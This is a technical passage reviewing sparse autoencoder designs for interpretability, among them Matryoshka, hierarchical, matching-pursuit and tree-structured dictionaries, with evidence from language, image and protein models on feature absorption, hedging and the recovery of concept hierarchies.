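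The gap still frees one active latent for use elsewhere. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the resulting improvement must exceed the error that the gap adds to the earlier prefixes, so absorption is less likely but still possible.

This protection works only between groups. If the superfamily latent and the merged latent belong to the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, and the loss again does not penalize the gap. One remedy is to draw the prefix lengths at random for each batch, so that a boundary sometimes falls between any two latents. Bussmann and colleagues tried both random and fixed lengths on a language model and chose fixed lengths, which scored slightly better.

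### Less absorption, at a small cost in reconstruction

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data in which the concepts form a tree and a child can occur only with its parent. When a child was present, the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents still activated, while an ordinary SAE's did not. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also matched the true ones with only slight mixing.

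They saw the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which activated on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its latent for female names still activated on both.

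The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a width of 65,536 and five prefixes, the shortest with 2,048 latents. Bussmann and colleagues repeated the first-letter experiment on this SAE and on six other designs. The table compares it with a BatchTopK SAE at an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
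| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The number of latents per letter also fell, so the lower absorption rate does not come from counting absorbing latents as splits. Some loss in reconstruction is expected when parent and child no longer share a latent. Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into Gemma-2-2B and found that, at the higher values of L0, its predictions were about as good as with other designs. Training took about 50% longer.

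Having several groups mattered more than the exact number. Using three groups instead of five improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but the language model performed much worse with the reconstructions, and the latents were harder to interpret. On models trained to play chess and Othello, the method showed no clear advantage in how well the latents recovered the state of the board.

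These absorption results all come from words and letters. For proteins, the most relevant dictionaries are those that Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) trained on ESM2-3B in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Dictionaries for the model behind ESMFold

ESM2-3B has three billion parameters and supplies the input for ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Parsan and colleagues trained L1, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on it, using ten million protein sequences and the outputs of layers 18 and 36. They followed the BatchTopK version of the Matryoshka method. For one dictionary, with a width of 10,240 and an average of 20 active latents per residue, they give the share of latents in each group, which works out as follows:

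| Group | Latents in the group (approx.) | Latents in the prefix (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 160 | 180 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,460 |
| 4 | 8,780 | 10,240 |

To compare the designs on language modelling, they replaced the output of layer 18 with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose on 10,000 held-out sequences. With fewer than ten active latents per residue, the loss rose by about 2.5 to 3.0 for all three designs. Guessing uniformly among the twenty amino acids gives a loss of about 3.0 in natural-log units, so the model could predict little from these reconstructions. As more latents became active, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs improved faster than L1 SAEs, and above 100 active latents the increase in loss was close to zero.

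For structure prediction, Parsan and colleagues used 17 proteins from CASP14, a blind test of structure-prediction programs. ESMFold normally combines all the layers of ESM2-3B, so they removed every layer except 36 and then replaced that one with an SAE's reconstruction. They compared the predicted structures with experimental ones by RMSD, which summarises the distances between corresponding backbone atoms once the two structures are superimposed:

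| Input to ESMFold from ESM2-3B | Mean RMSD from experiment (Å) |
|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 |
| Layer 36 only | 2.9 |
| SAE reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 |
| Nothing | 15.1 |

The reconstruction keeps most of the information ESMFold needs, at least for proteins it already predicts well. Parsan and colleagues had excluded proteins with a prediction error above 10 Å. Predictions from the reconstruction differed from those based on the original layer 36 by 3.1 Å on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 Å, which suggests that the predictions for a few proteins changed a great deal.

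Parsan and colleagues state that Matryoshka SAEs match or exceed the other two designs on both language modelling and structure prediction, but they publish numbers for all three designs only on language modelling. Their structure results cover one SAE and a series of Matryoshka SAEs with different L0 values. In that series, 8 to 32 active latents were enough for reasonable predictions.

They also repeated Simon and Zou's matching of latents to Swiss-Prot labels, with 476 concepts and the same cutoff of an F1 above 0.5. The dictionaries had 20,480 latents with 100 active at a time:

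| Model and SAE | Concepts matched (of 476) | Domains matched (of 256) | Matching pairs of latent and concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-3B, Matryoshka | 233 | 193 | 2,677 |
| ESM2-3B, TopK | 233 | 195 | 2,461 |
| Smallest ESM-2, Matryoshka | 72 | 50 | 287 |
| Smallest ESM-2, TopK | 95 | 72 | 844 |

The size of the protein model mattered much more than the SAE's design. On the smallest ESM-2, the Matryoshka SAE matched fewer concepts than TopK, so nested training can sometimes hurt.

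The tie on ESM2-3B is not evidence about absorption either way. Under InterPLM's scoring, a latent could fail to activate on half of the labelled domains, because subfamily latents activate there instead, and still count as a match. A Matryoshka SAE that fixed every such failure would score no higher in this table. Swiss-Prot's domain labels also omit the PA clan and other superfamilies, so a dictionary could not raise its score by keeping latents for them.

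### A hydrophobicity latent in the first group

A latent from the first group of the 10,240-latent dictionary illustrates a hierarchy most clearly. Its activation correlates strongly with hydrophobicity, the tendency of an amino acid to avoid water. Hydrophobic residues usually lie in the core of a folded protein, so Parsan and colleagues tested whether suppressing this latent would make ESMFold predict a more exposed structure.

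They added the latent's decoder direction, multiplied by −0.275, to the layer 36 output for myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The predicted surface area accessible to water rose by 31.5%, from about 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms, and the backbone moved by 2.76 Å. ESM2-3B's own amino acid predictions shifted towards residues that attract water. The structure changed even when ESMFold received the correct sequence, so altering the layer was enough to produce the effect.

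As a control, Parsan and colleagues steered with one random latent from each group. The latent from the first group changed the surface area by about half a percent, and the other three had no effect. Steering with the hydrophobicity latent in the positive direction made the predicted sequence more hydrophobic, as expected. But the surface area hardly changed at weaker settings and grew by 16% at the strongest, instead of shrinking. Part of the effect on structure may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations rather than from hydrophobicity.

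Parsan and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE because they expected its early latents to be broad and therefore to steer many kinds of protein. They report the result for a single protein and did not try a comparable latent from a TopK SAE. They also acknowledge that a linear probe or a smaller protein model might have had the same effect.

This example shows that one of the first 20 latents represents something common to nearly all proteins. It does not show that superfamilies come before families, because hydrophobicity is a property of individual residues, not a grouping of proteins. Parsan and colleagues did not compare the groups with the levels of any protein classification or measure absorption. They note that they did not report the effect of the number and size of the groups.

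The group sizes make a neat division by level unlikely. Pfam alone has 709 clans, and the first two groups have only 180 latents in total, some of which must represent properties such as hydrophobicity. Most superfamily latents, if they exist, would have to be in the third or fourth group. A superfamily latent in the fourth group would have no protection from absorption, since the latents for its families could only be in the same group or an earlier one.

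Parsan and colleagues promised to release their trained dictionaries, so a direct test is feasible. A researcher could find the best latent for each InterPro superfamily, note which Matryoshka group it belongs to, and check which families within the superfamily it fails to activate on. Running the same check on a TopK dictionary of the same width and L0 would show whether nested training prevents any of these failures.

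### Feature hedging

The main objection to the method is that a narrow prefix, with too few latents for all the concepts in the data, can reduce its error by mixing parts of the concepts it leaves out into the latents it has. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

They demonstrated hedging with an SAE that had a single latent and artificial data with two orthogonal concepts. The parent occurred in 25% of the inputs and the child in a fifth of those. The latent's encoder and decoder directions both contained the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength, although the latent should have learned the parent alone. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in does not make the latent activate more often.

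| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The limit on active latents | The reconstruction error |
| Latents in the dictionary | One for the parent and one for the child | One for the parent only |
| Effect on the parent's latent | It is silent on the child's cases | Its direction includes part of the child |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | Wider | Narrower |
| Concepts affected | Nested | Any that are correlated |

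Hedging can also affect concepts that tend not to occur together. When Chanin and colleagues made a second concept less likely in the presence of the first, the latent for the first acquired a negative component for the second. Protein subfamilies are mutually exclusive, so a latent for one subfamily may acquire negative components for its siblings.

The three-subfamily example shows why a Matryoshka loss encourages this. Suppose the first prefix has one latent for the superfamily and the later groups have enough latents to correct whatever it gets wrong. Ignoring the decoder's constant term and all other proteins, the average squared errors over the members are:

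| Superfamily latent in the first prefix | Error of the first prefix | Error of the whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Points along $s$, active on all members | 1.00 | 0 |
| Points along $s$, silent on the 20% subfamily | 1.20 | 0 |
| Points along the best mixture of $s$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ | 0.61 | 0 |

The nested loss penalises the gap, as intended, but it is lower for the mixture than for the faithful latent. The best mixture has components of 0.84 along $s$ and 0.47, 0.23 and 0.14 along the three subfamilies, so it is weighted towards the largest. Its activation is 1.31 on members of that subfamily and 0.98 on members of the smallest, although both contain the same amount of $s$. A researcher using a high activation threshold could mistake this difference for partial absorption.

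*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that process images and text, objects that every later prefix reuses the early directions, so an error in a broad latent also affects the narrower ones. In the example, the latent for the largest subfamily has to supply what the mixture lacks and remove the parts of the other two subfamilies, so its cosine similarity with $c_1$ is only 0.72.

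To measure hedging in trained SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a finished SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should move along the new latents' directions as they lose the parts that the new latents now represent. They subtracted the movement expected along random directions and compared the result with a copy trained for the same time without the extra latents. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far more severe at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536.

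The narrowest SAE in that experiment had 128 latents. Parsan and colleagues' first prefix has about 20 latents and their second about 180, and ESM2-3B's activations have slightly more dimensions than Gemma-2-2B's. Their early latents are therefore likely to hedge heavily, and the hydrophobicity latent may contain parts of many concepts that are common in hydrophobic residues. This could also explain the latent's uneven effects on structure.

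### Balancing the two errors

Chanin and colleagues address their own objection by keeping the nested prefixes and reducing the weight of the narrow ones. For nested concepts, absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive one, so the two can cancel. They multiply each prefix's loss by a weight $\beta_m$, which is 1 for the full dictionary. Setting all the other weights to 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and setting them all to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE.

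On artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, an inner-prefix weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. When the children's frequencies were 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the parent's latent still contained some of the most common child and was partly suppressed by the rarest. Subfamilies usually differ in size, so most superfamilies would require the same compromise.

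For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five prefixes and set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 gave less splitting and better sparse probing than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, while absorption remained low. However, larger weights for the narrow prefixes gave better scores on a benchmark that tests whether removing a few latents can erase an unwanted association, such as that between a profession and a gender. Bussmann and colleagues had found the same when they weighted each prefix by the number of latents it adds, and that version also had more absorption.

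The balance therefore helps but does not fully solve the problem, and the best setting depends on the purpose. For counting latents per superfamily, hedging is the less damaging error. A hedged superfamily latent remains active on all its members, so a k-sparse probe with $k = 1$ can still find it, whereas a latent with gaps may fail to match the superfamily at all. Hedging is more of a problem for steering, because adding the latent's direction also pushes the protein towards the largest subfamily.

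### Prefix order and biological rank

Even with perfect balance, the training loss contains no information about biological ranks. A latent enters an early prefix if it reduces the reconstruction error there. If its decoder direction has length one and it activates at strength $a$ on a share $p$ of residues, the average squared error falls by up to

$$p\,a^2$$

A parent concept is at least as frequent as any of its children, so ordering latents by frequency alone would put each parent before its own children. It would not sort a whole classification by level, because a family with thousands of sequenced members can be more frequent than a small superfamily elsewhere in the hierarchy, and the family's latent would then come first. Frequency also depends on which organisms researchers have sequenced.

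Strength can reverse the order even within a single superfamily. Suppose a superfamily has twelve equal families whose members have the activation $s + b\,c_i$, with a family component eight times as long as the shared one ($b = 8$). A latent along $s$ reduces the squared error by 1 on every member. A merged latent for one family reduces it by 65 on a twelfth of the members, an average of 5.4, so it lowers the error of an early prefix more than the superfamily latent does. A hedged latent that mixes all twelve families gives a slightly larger average reduction of 6.3, but its cosine similarity with $s$ is only 0.40. Once the prefix is large enough for all twelve family latents, they reconstruct every member exactly, and adding a superfamily latent cannot reduce the error further. Nested training would then lose the superfamily just as ordinary training does.

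The order of the latents may also vary between training runs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents each time, so a superfamily latent could appear in the second group in one run and the fourth in another.

The closest published test of rank used photographs of organisms. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a Matryoshka SAE on an image model, with five groups sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the iNaturalist collection. For each latent, the researchers found the lowest common ancestor of the species that activated it, then calculated the average depth of these ancestors in the taxonomy for each group. The averages were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. They would have risen by about one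 per group, or four in total, if each group had matched its intended rank, but they rose by 0.73, with a dip at the second group. Later latents were somewhat narrower on average, but a latent's group did not reliably predict its taxonomic rank.

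## Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy, and tests of whether it holds

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which latent is the parent of which, so researchers have to work out after training whether, for example, an elastase latent belongs under a superfamily latent. Several newer designs build parent-child links into the SAE, or change how it selects latents so that a child has to add to what its parent already supplies. Most of the evidence on these designs comes from text and images.

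### A small dictionary inside each parent latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work on how language models represent categories. In that work, the vector for "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, which is the same form as $s + c_i$ in the superfamily example. The distinguishing vectors for all breeds lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

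Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) has a top level that works like a TopK SAE. Each top-level latent is a parent with its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 children. The H-SAE processes an activation $x$ as follows:

1. The top-level encoder keeps the 32 most active parents.
2. For each of these parents, a matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ projects $x$ into the parent's own subspace, which has four dimensions if there are 16 children and eight if there are 64.
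3. The parent's dictionary, $h_j$, reconstructs the projection using only its most active child.
4. A second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, maps the result back to the original space.

If $K$ is the set of active parents, $z_j$ the activation of parent $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder direction, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, h_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x) \Big)$$

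In an ordinary TopK SAE, merging a superfamily and one of its subfamilies into one latent frees an active latent for other uses. In an H-SAE, merging frees no place, because a child does not count towards the limit of 32. A parent for $s$ with a child for $c_3$ takes up one place, the same as a merged latent for $s + c_3$.

The design still allows merging. The training loss includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that parents help with reconstruction as well as switch on their dictionaries. A merged latent at the top level lowers this error because it reconstructs $c_3$ as well as $s$. A wide top level could have room for many such latents, and the superfamily latent could then stay inactive on their subfamilies.

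The results fit this account. Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs and TopK SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, run on Wikipedia articles in many languages. On the first-letter test from *SAEBench*, the H-SAEs had less absorption than the TopK SAEs. Their absorption still grew with width, but more slowly. The H-SAEs also had better reconstruction, and one with 64 children per parent matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation.

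Muchane and colleagues also tested for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for a French and an English full stop. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. The overlap was also higher in the H-SAE for the other five language pairs, but most of its latents still differed between English and French.

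The paper's examples show that child latents are not always subtypes of their parent. A "marriage" latent has children for engagement and divorce, and a "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford, which is a place within the region. A protein H-SAE could similarly learn a parent latent for the trypsin domain with children that respond to different stretches of the chain, producing an orderly tree that does not represent subfamilies.

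Protein classifications also have more than two levels. If the parents in an H-SAE represent families and the children subfamilies, any superfamily latent must share the top level with its own families, where the design does little to protect it. Superfamilies vary widely in how many families they contain, but every parent in an H-SAE has the same number of children.

### Choosing latents one at a time

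Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. A standard SAE computes all its latent activations at once. Their design, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one after another. It starts with the residual $r_0 = x - b$, where $b$ is a constant vector, and repeats three operations:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j \; d_j \cdot r_t, \qquad a_t = d_{j_t} \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - a_t\, d_{j_t}$$

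That is, it finds the latent whose decoder direction best matches what remains of the activation, sets the latent's activation to the size of the match, and subtracts the latent's contribution. All decoder directions have length one, so the new residual is at right angles to the direction just used:

$$d_{j_t} \cdot r_{t+1} = d_{j_t} \cdot r_t - a_t = 0$$

The next latent can therefore explain only what the last one left out. Costa and colleagues expected this to suit hierarchies in which parents and children have perpendicular directions but siblings may overlap, an arrangement they call conditional orthogonality.

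Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with other SAEs on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. When siblings overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but gave siblings negative components of each other, as expected from hedging. Only MP-SAE recovered the relations both between levels and within them, but it also began to fail when the siblings were much more similar.

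This success did not carry over to a language model. *Tree SAE* compared several designs on GPT-2 Small, and MP-SAE had the best reconstructions but clearly more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE.

The superfamily example suggests why. A member of the smallest subfamily has the activation $s + c_3$. If the dictionary has separate latents for $s$ and $c_3$, each matches the activation with a strength of 1, and matching pursuit needs two steps to reconstruct it. If the dictionary also has a latent that merges the two, the algorithm picks it first because it matches with a strength of 1.41. This leaves no residual, so the superfamily latent is never active on this protein. Matching pursuit prevents a parent latent from repeating what a child has already reconstructed, but it favors a child that also includes the parent's direction. When the number of steps is limited, training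 therefore favors merging, as it does in a TopK SAE.

Even without a merged latent, the encoder can miss the superfamily latent because of the order in which it selects latents. If the subfamily component is eight times as long as $s$, the encoder selects the subfamily latent first, and the superfamily latent matches with a strength of only 1. The encoder will then select any other concept in the protein with a stronger match, and may run out of steps before it reaches the superfamily latent.

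Most of the experiments in the original paper used image models and models that combine images with text. On CLIP, which represents pictures and captions in one space, standard SAEs learned many latents that respond only to pictures or only to captions, while MP-SAE learned more that respond to both. MP-SAE thus reduced the division between picture and caption latents, but in GPT-2 Small it worsened the division of broad concepts into narrow ones. Costa and colleagues say they wanted to find out what an encoder with these assumptions would uncover, and did not intend MP-SAE as a superior design. They warn that the assumptions may not suit every kind of data.

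### Children that need an active parent

In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues give every latent a place in a tree. The latents form two or four layers, and each one has either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent at all. Write $f_i(x)$ for the activation that the encoder computes for latent $i$ and $p(i)$ for its parent. The final activation is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if latent } i \text{ has no parent} \\ f_i(x) & \text{if } f_{p(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

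If the superfamily latent is inactive on an elastase, this rule also deactivates any elastase latent below it. The reconstruction then lacks both latents' contributions, so gaps in the superfamily latent's coverage increase reconstruction error.

The rule has two loopholes. An elastase latent without a parent can activate freely and absorb the superfamily direction, as in an ordinary SAE. A parent can also satisfy the rule with a tiny activation that contributes almost nothing. Cao and colleagues try to close the second loophole with a loss for each layer, like the prefix losses of a Matryoshka SAE. A parent then has to help reconstruct the input before its children add anything.

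A fixed tree would leave many children under parents that seldom activate, where they would never learn. Training therefore reassigns children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens. For each parent, it sums the reconstruction error over all inputs where that parent is active, then assigns the available children one at a time to the parent with the most error per child. Unlike in the H-SAE, a large or varied superfamily can therefore have more children than a small one.

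Cao and colleagues also show that joint activity is poor evidence of a parent-child relation. Earlier work often treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active on nearly all the inputs where the other was. In one of Cao and colleagues' dictionaries, this criterion makes latent 1343, which responds to times of day and days of the week, the parent of latent 15275, which responds to political words such as "Republican". Latent 1343 is only faintly active on those words. Another latent was active on a fifth of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet it met the criterion as the parent of most others.

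A protein dictionary has similar candidates. The hydrophobicity latent that Parsan and colleagues found in ESM2-3B could be active whenever a buried-helix latent is active, in any protein family. It would then count as the parent of latents for helices that have no common ancestor.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a requirement about directions. They train a linear probe to predict when the child is active and take the probe's direction, $d^*$, as the true direction of the child's concept. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of parent and child, the score for the pair is

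$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

A high score means that both latents contribute to the child's concept. The political latent fails because latent 1343 adds almost nothing in that direction. For proteins, the result would depend on the negative examples. A probe that separates elastases from all other proteins can use the superfamily direction. One that separates them only from other PA clan proteases gains nothing from it, so the test would reject a genuine parent.

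On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,600 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. More of their parent-child pairs also passed a strict version of the direction test, which required both latents to be among the five in the dictionary closest to $d^*$. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, so each seems to cover a different subset of the parent's cases. Some pairs in the tree still fail the direction test, and Cao and colleagues report more inactive latents than in other designs.

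In a related design, *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) trains a series of SAEs together with the parent-child links between their latents, using an additional loss to keep parents and children aligned.

### Guiding latents with protein annotations

The papers that introduced the H-SAE, MP-SAE and Tree SAE report no tests on models of proteins or DNA. Apart from the Matryoshka dictionaries already described, the only design here that comes from biology is ProtSAE (2025), which uses annotations to guide the latents of a protein language model during training. The annotations therefore influence what the latents represent, whereas the other designs take their hierarchy from patterns in the activations, and researchers compare it with the annotations afterwards.

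A simple form of guidance reserves one latent for each label and penalises it for disagreeing with the annotators. If $y_g(x)$ is 1 for members of category $g$ and 0 for everything else, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \mu \sum_g \ell\big(f_g(x),\, y_g(x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the disagreement and $\mu$ sets its weight. For a split concept, this is just what the dictionary needs. An unguided superfamily latent can go silent on elastases at no cost, while a guided one pays a penalty for every elastase it misses.

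But the guided latent can look equally good when the model has no superfamily concept. Take the two hypothetical models of a superfamily with twelve equal families again, the first with activations $s + c_i$ and the second with unrelated vectors $u_i$. In the first model, a guided latent can detect $s$. In the second, its encoder can use the sum of all twelve family directions:

$$(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_{12}) \cdot u_i = 1$$

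This holds for every family if the directions are orthogonal and have length one. Both latents have an F1 of 1 for the superfamily. In the second model, the annotators supplied the grouping, and the latent only adds up twelve separate detectors.

Reconstruction sometimes separates the two cases. The table gives the share of a member's squared length that the best single decoder direction can explain:

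| How the model represents the superfamily | Share explained by one latent |
|---|---|
| Common direction, family component of equal length | 54% |
| Common direction, family component eight times as long | 10% |
| No common direction | 8% |

A latent that explains half of each member's activation clearly reflects something in the model. But when a superfamily's members share little, the figures for a real latent and an imposed one are almost the same.

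False labels would make a better control. A researcher could take twelve families from twelve different superfamilies, label them as one superfamily and train a guided latent on that label. If it scores as well as the latents for real superfamilies, high scores are not evidence that the model groups proteins by superfamily. The researcher could also leave one family unlabelled, provided that training does not treat its members as negatives. A latent that detects $s$ should activate on the unlabelled family, whereas a latent that only sums the directions of the other eleven families should not.

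The same caution applies to the links between levels. If the labels are used to train a superfamily latent to activate wherever a family latent does, the finished dictionary will probably show that pattern, and a researcher can't then cite it as a discovery about the model. An imposed superfamily latent may still be useful for finding proteins or steering the model, but it can't show whether the model already represented the superfamily.

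### Four measures of a working hierarchy

With so many designs making similar claims, researchers need a common test. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues propose several measures and apply them to six SAE designs trained on image models. Four of the measures concern how parents and children activate together. Write $a_p$ and $a_c$ for the activations of a parent and a child:

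- Activation implication is the share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active, $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$. A low value indicates hard absorption, in which the child's activity goes with a silent parent.
- Activation dominance is the share of inputs with both active on which the parent is at least as strong, $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\, a_c > 0)$.
- Refinement frequency is the share of the parent's active inputs on which at least one of its children is active.
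- Conditional correlation is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child, over all inputs where some child is active.

Two further measures check whether the links make sense. One tests whether a child's images resemble each other more than the parent's do, as they should if the child is more specific. The other tests whether siblings respond to similar images.

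Only the H-SAE has a built-in tree. For the other designs, Grandien and colleagues linked a parent latent to a child latent if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation over 500,000 images. They then removed small isolated groups and latents with very many children, and calculated the measures on another 500,000 images.

This rule misses cases where a superfamily latent is inactive on a subfamily because a merged latent fires instead. The two latents are never active together, so the rule doesn't link them, and none of the measures counts the failure. A dictionary could miss a fifth of every superfamily this way and still score well on the remaining links. The measures therefore mainly test for problems other than hard absorption.

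### Results by design

All the dictionaries had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time. The table shows the results for CLIP, including those for two Matryoshka designs. One nests the width, like those of Bussmann and colleagues, and the other nests the sparsity, so that the same latents must reconstruct the input at several values of $k$. A third design in the table, from Li and Ren's *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divides the latents into groups and applies a different sparsity penalty to each.

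| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper | How parents and children activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | Low dominance, correlation and refinement frequency |
| Li and Ren's groups | 974 | 3 | No better than TopK, often slightly worse |
| Matryoshka, nested width | 1,012 | 2 | Better overall than TopK |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | Generally better again, with high refinement frequency |
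| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | High refinement frequency by design, poor correlation |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | Too little joint activity for any links |

The ordinary TopK SAE did better than one might expect. About a third of its latents fitted into a hierarchy, and children were usually more specific than their parents. But activation was inconsistent, as parents often activated more weakly than their children or when none of their children were active.

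Nesting the width improved the activation measures but mostly linked broad latents to other broad latents. The child latents were hardly more specific than randomly chosen ones. If the same happened in a protein model, the dictionary might link "membrane protein" with "helix" and leave protein families out of the hierarchy.

Only nesting the sparsity produced a hierarchy with many latents below the second level, but some of this depth comes from near-duplicates. About 1,700 of its latents had a sibling that was active on largely the same images, and the overlap was greatest at the lower levels. A high refinement frequency is less impressive if several of the children respond to nearly the same thing.

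The H-SAE did worst on meaning. Its parents were typically more specific than their children, the reverse of a proper hierarchy. In one example, the parent responds to living rooms and kitchens, but its children have no recognisable connection to it. This seems to contradict the sensible trees that Muchane and colleagues found in text. However, their top levels had thousands of parents, while this one had 361, and narrow dictionaries are prone to hedging. The settings may explain the difference as much as the design or the type of data.

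Grandien and colleagues could get a hierarchy for MP-SAE only by linking latents with a different similarity measure. The scores were 0.12 for activation implication, 0.94 for dominance, 0.40 for refinement frequency and 0.34 for conditional correlation. The high dominance score is misleading on its own because it covers only the few cases in which parent and child were active together. The supposed parent was inactive on 88% of the child's inputs. One would expect this if matching pursuit selects a merged latent that makes the parent redundant. But the children in this hierarchy were almost never more specific than their parents, so many of the pairs may not be real parent-child pairs.

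The pattern was similar for DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problems more to how SAEs are trained than to the models. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

### Parents that fade as their children strengthen

In soft absorption, the parent's activation falls as the child's rises, even if the input contains the parent concept just as strongly.

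The encoder and decoder directions from Chanin and colleagues' proof show how this can work. Let the input be $s + t\,c$, where $t$ is the strength of the child concept, and let $\delta$ again be the degree of absorption. As long as $\delta t$ is at most 1, the parent's activation is $1 - \delta t$ and the child's is $t$, and the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta t)\,s + t\,(c + \delta s) = s + t\,c$$

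The table compares a faithful dictionary ($\delta = 0$) with a half-absorbed one ($\delta = 0.5$). Both reconstruct every input exactly.

| Strength of the child concept | Child's activation | Parent's activation, faithful | Parent's activation, half-absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |

On the first three inputs, the half-absorbed parent passes the activation implication test, but its correlation with the child is −1. On the last input, the parent does not activate at all, which is hard absorption, the end point of soft absorption. In a protein model, a half-absorbed superfamily latent would activate most weakly on the most typical elastases and more strongly on doubtful ones, so ranking proteins by its activation would put the clearest members of the subfamily last.

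In Grandien and colleagues' experiments, the average conditional correlation was positive for every design, but many parents in each design had a negative correlation.

Neither dominance nor correlation is conclusive for a single pair. The faithful parent in the table has no positive correlation with its child, because its activation never changes, and it is weaker than the child on the last two inputs. A superfamily whose family component is eight times as long as the shared one would have a dominance score of 0 even in a faithful dictionary, because the family is the stronger signal in the model itself. A negative correlation is a more specific warning sign, but it could also arise if the model represents the superfamily more weakly in typical elastases. A researcher can check this by measuring the superfamily direction in the model's activations with a linear probe. If that measurement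 stays constant while the parent latent fades, the dictionary is causing the fading.

### A check against known categories

Measures that work without labels could still give high scores to hierarchies that make no sense to people. Grandien and colleagues tested their measure of specificity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them animals, which an established hierarchy groups into broader categories. They treated each class as a perfect latent, active only on its own images. The measure scored the child as more specific than the parent in 94% of pairs, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86.

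This validates the measures of meaning. It can't validate the dictionaries, because it involved no SAE. It can't validate the activation measures either, because class labels are either on or off and a perfect parent label is always on when its child is.

The hierarchies learned by actual SAEs follow biology only loosely. In the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE, a "birds" latent has a child for chickens, which has children for hens, roosters and eggs, although eggs are not a kind of chicken. Angels also appear under birds, presumably because of their wings. Another parent groups swimming pools with billiard tables, which look nothing alike but share the word "pool" in the captions that CLIP learned from. In that case the dictionary may well be correct about CLIP, even though the link doesn't belong in a taxonomy of objects.

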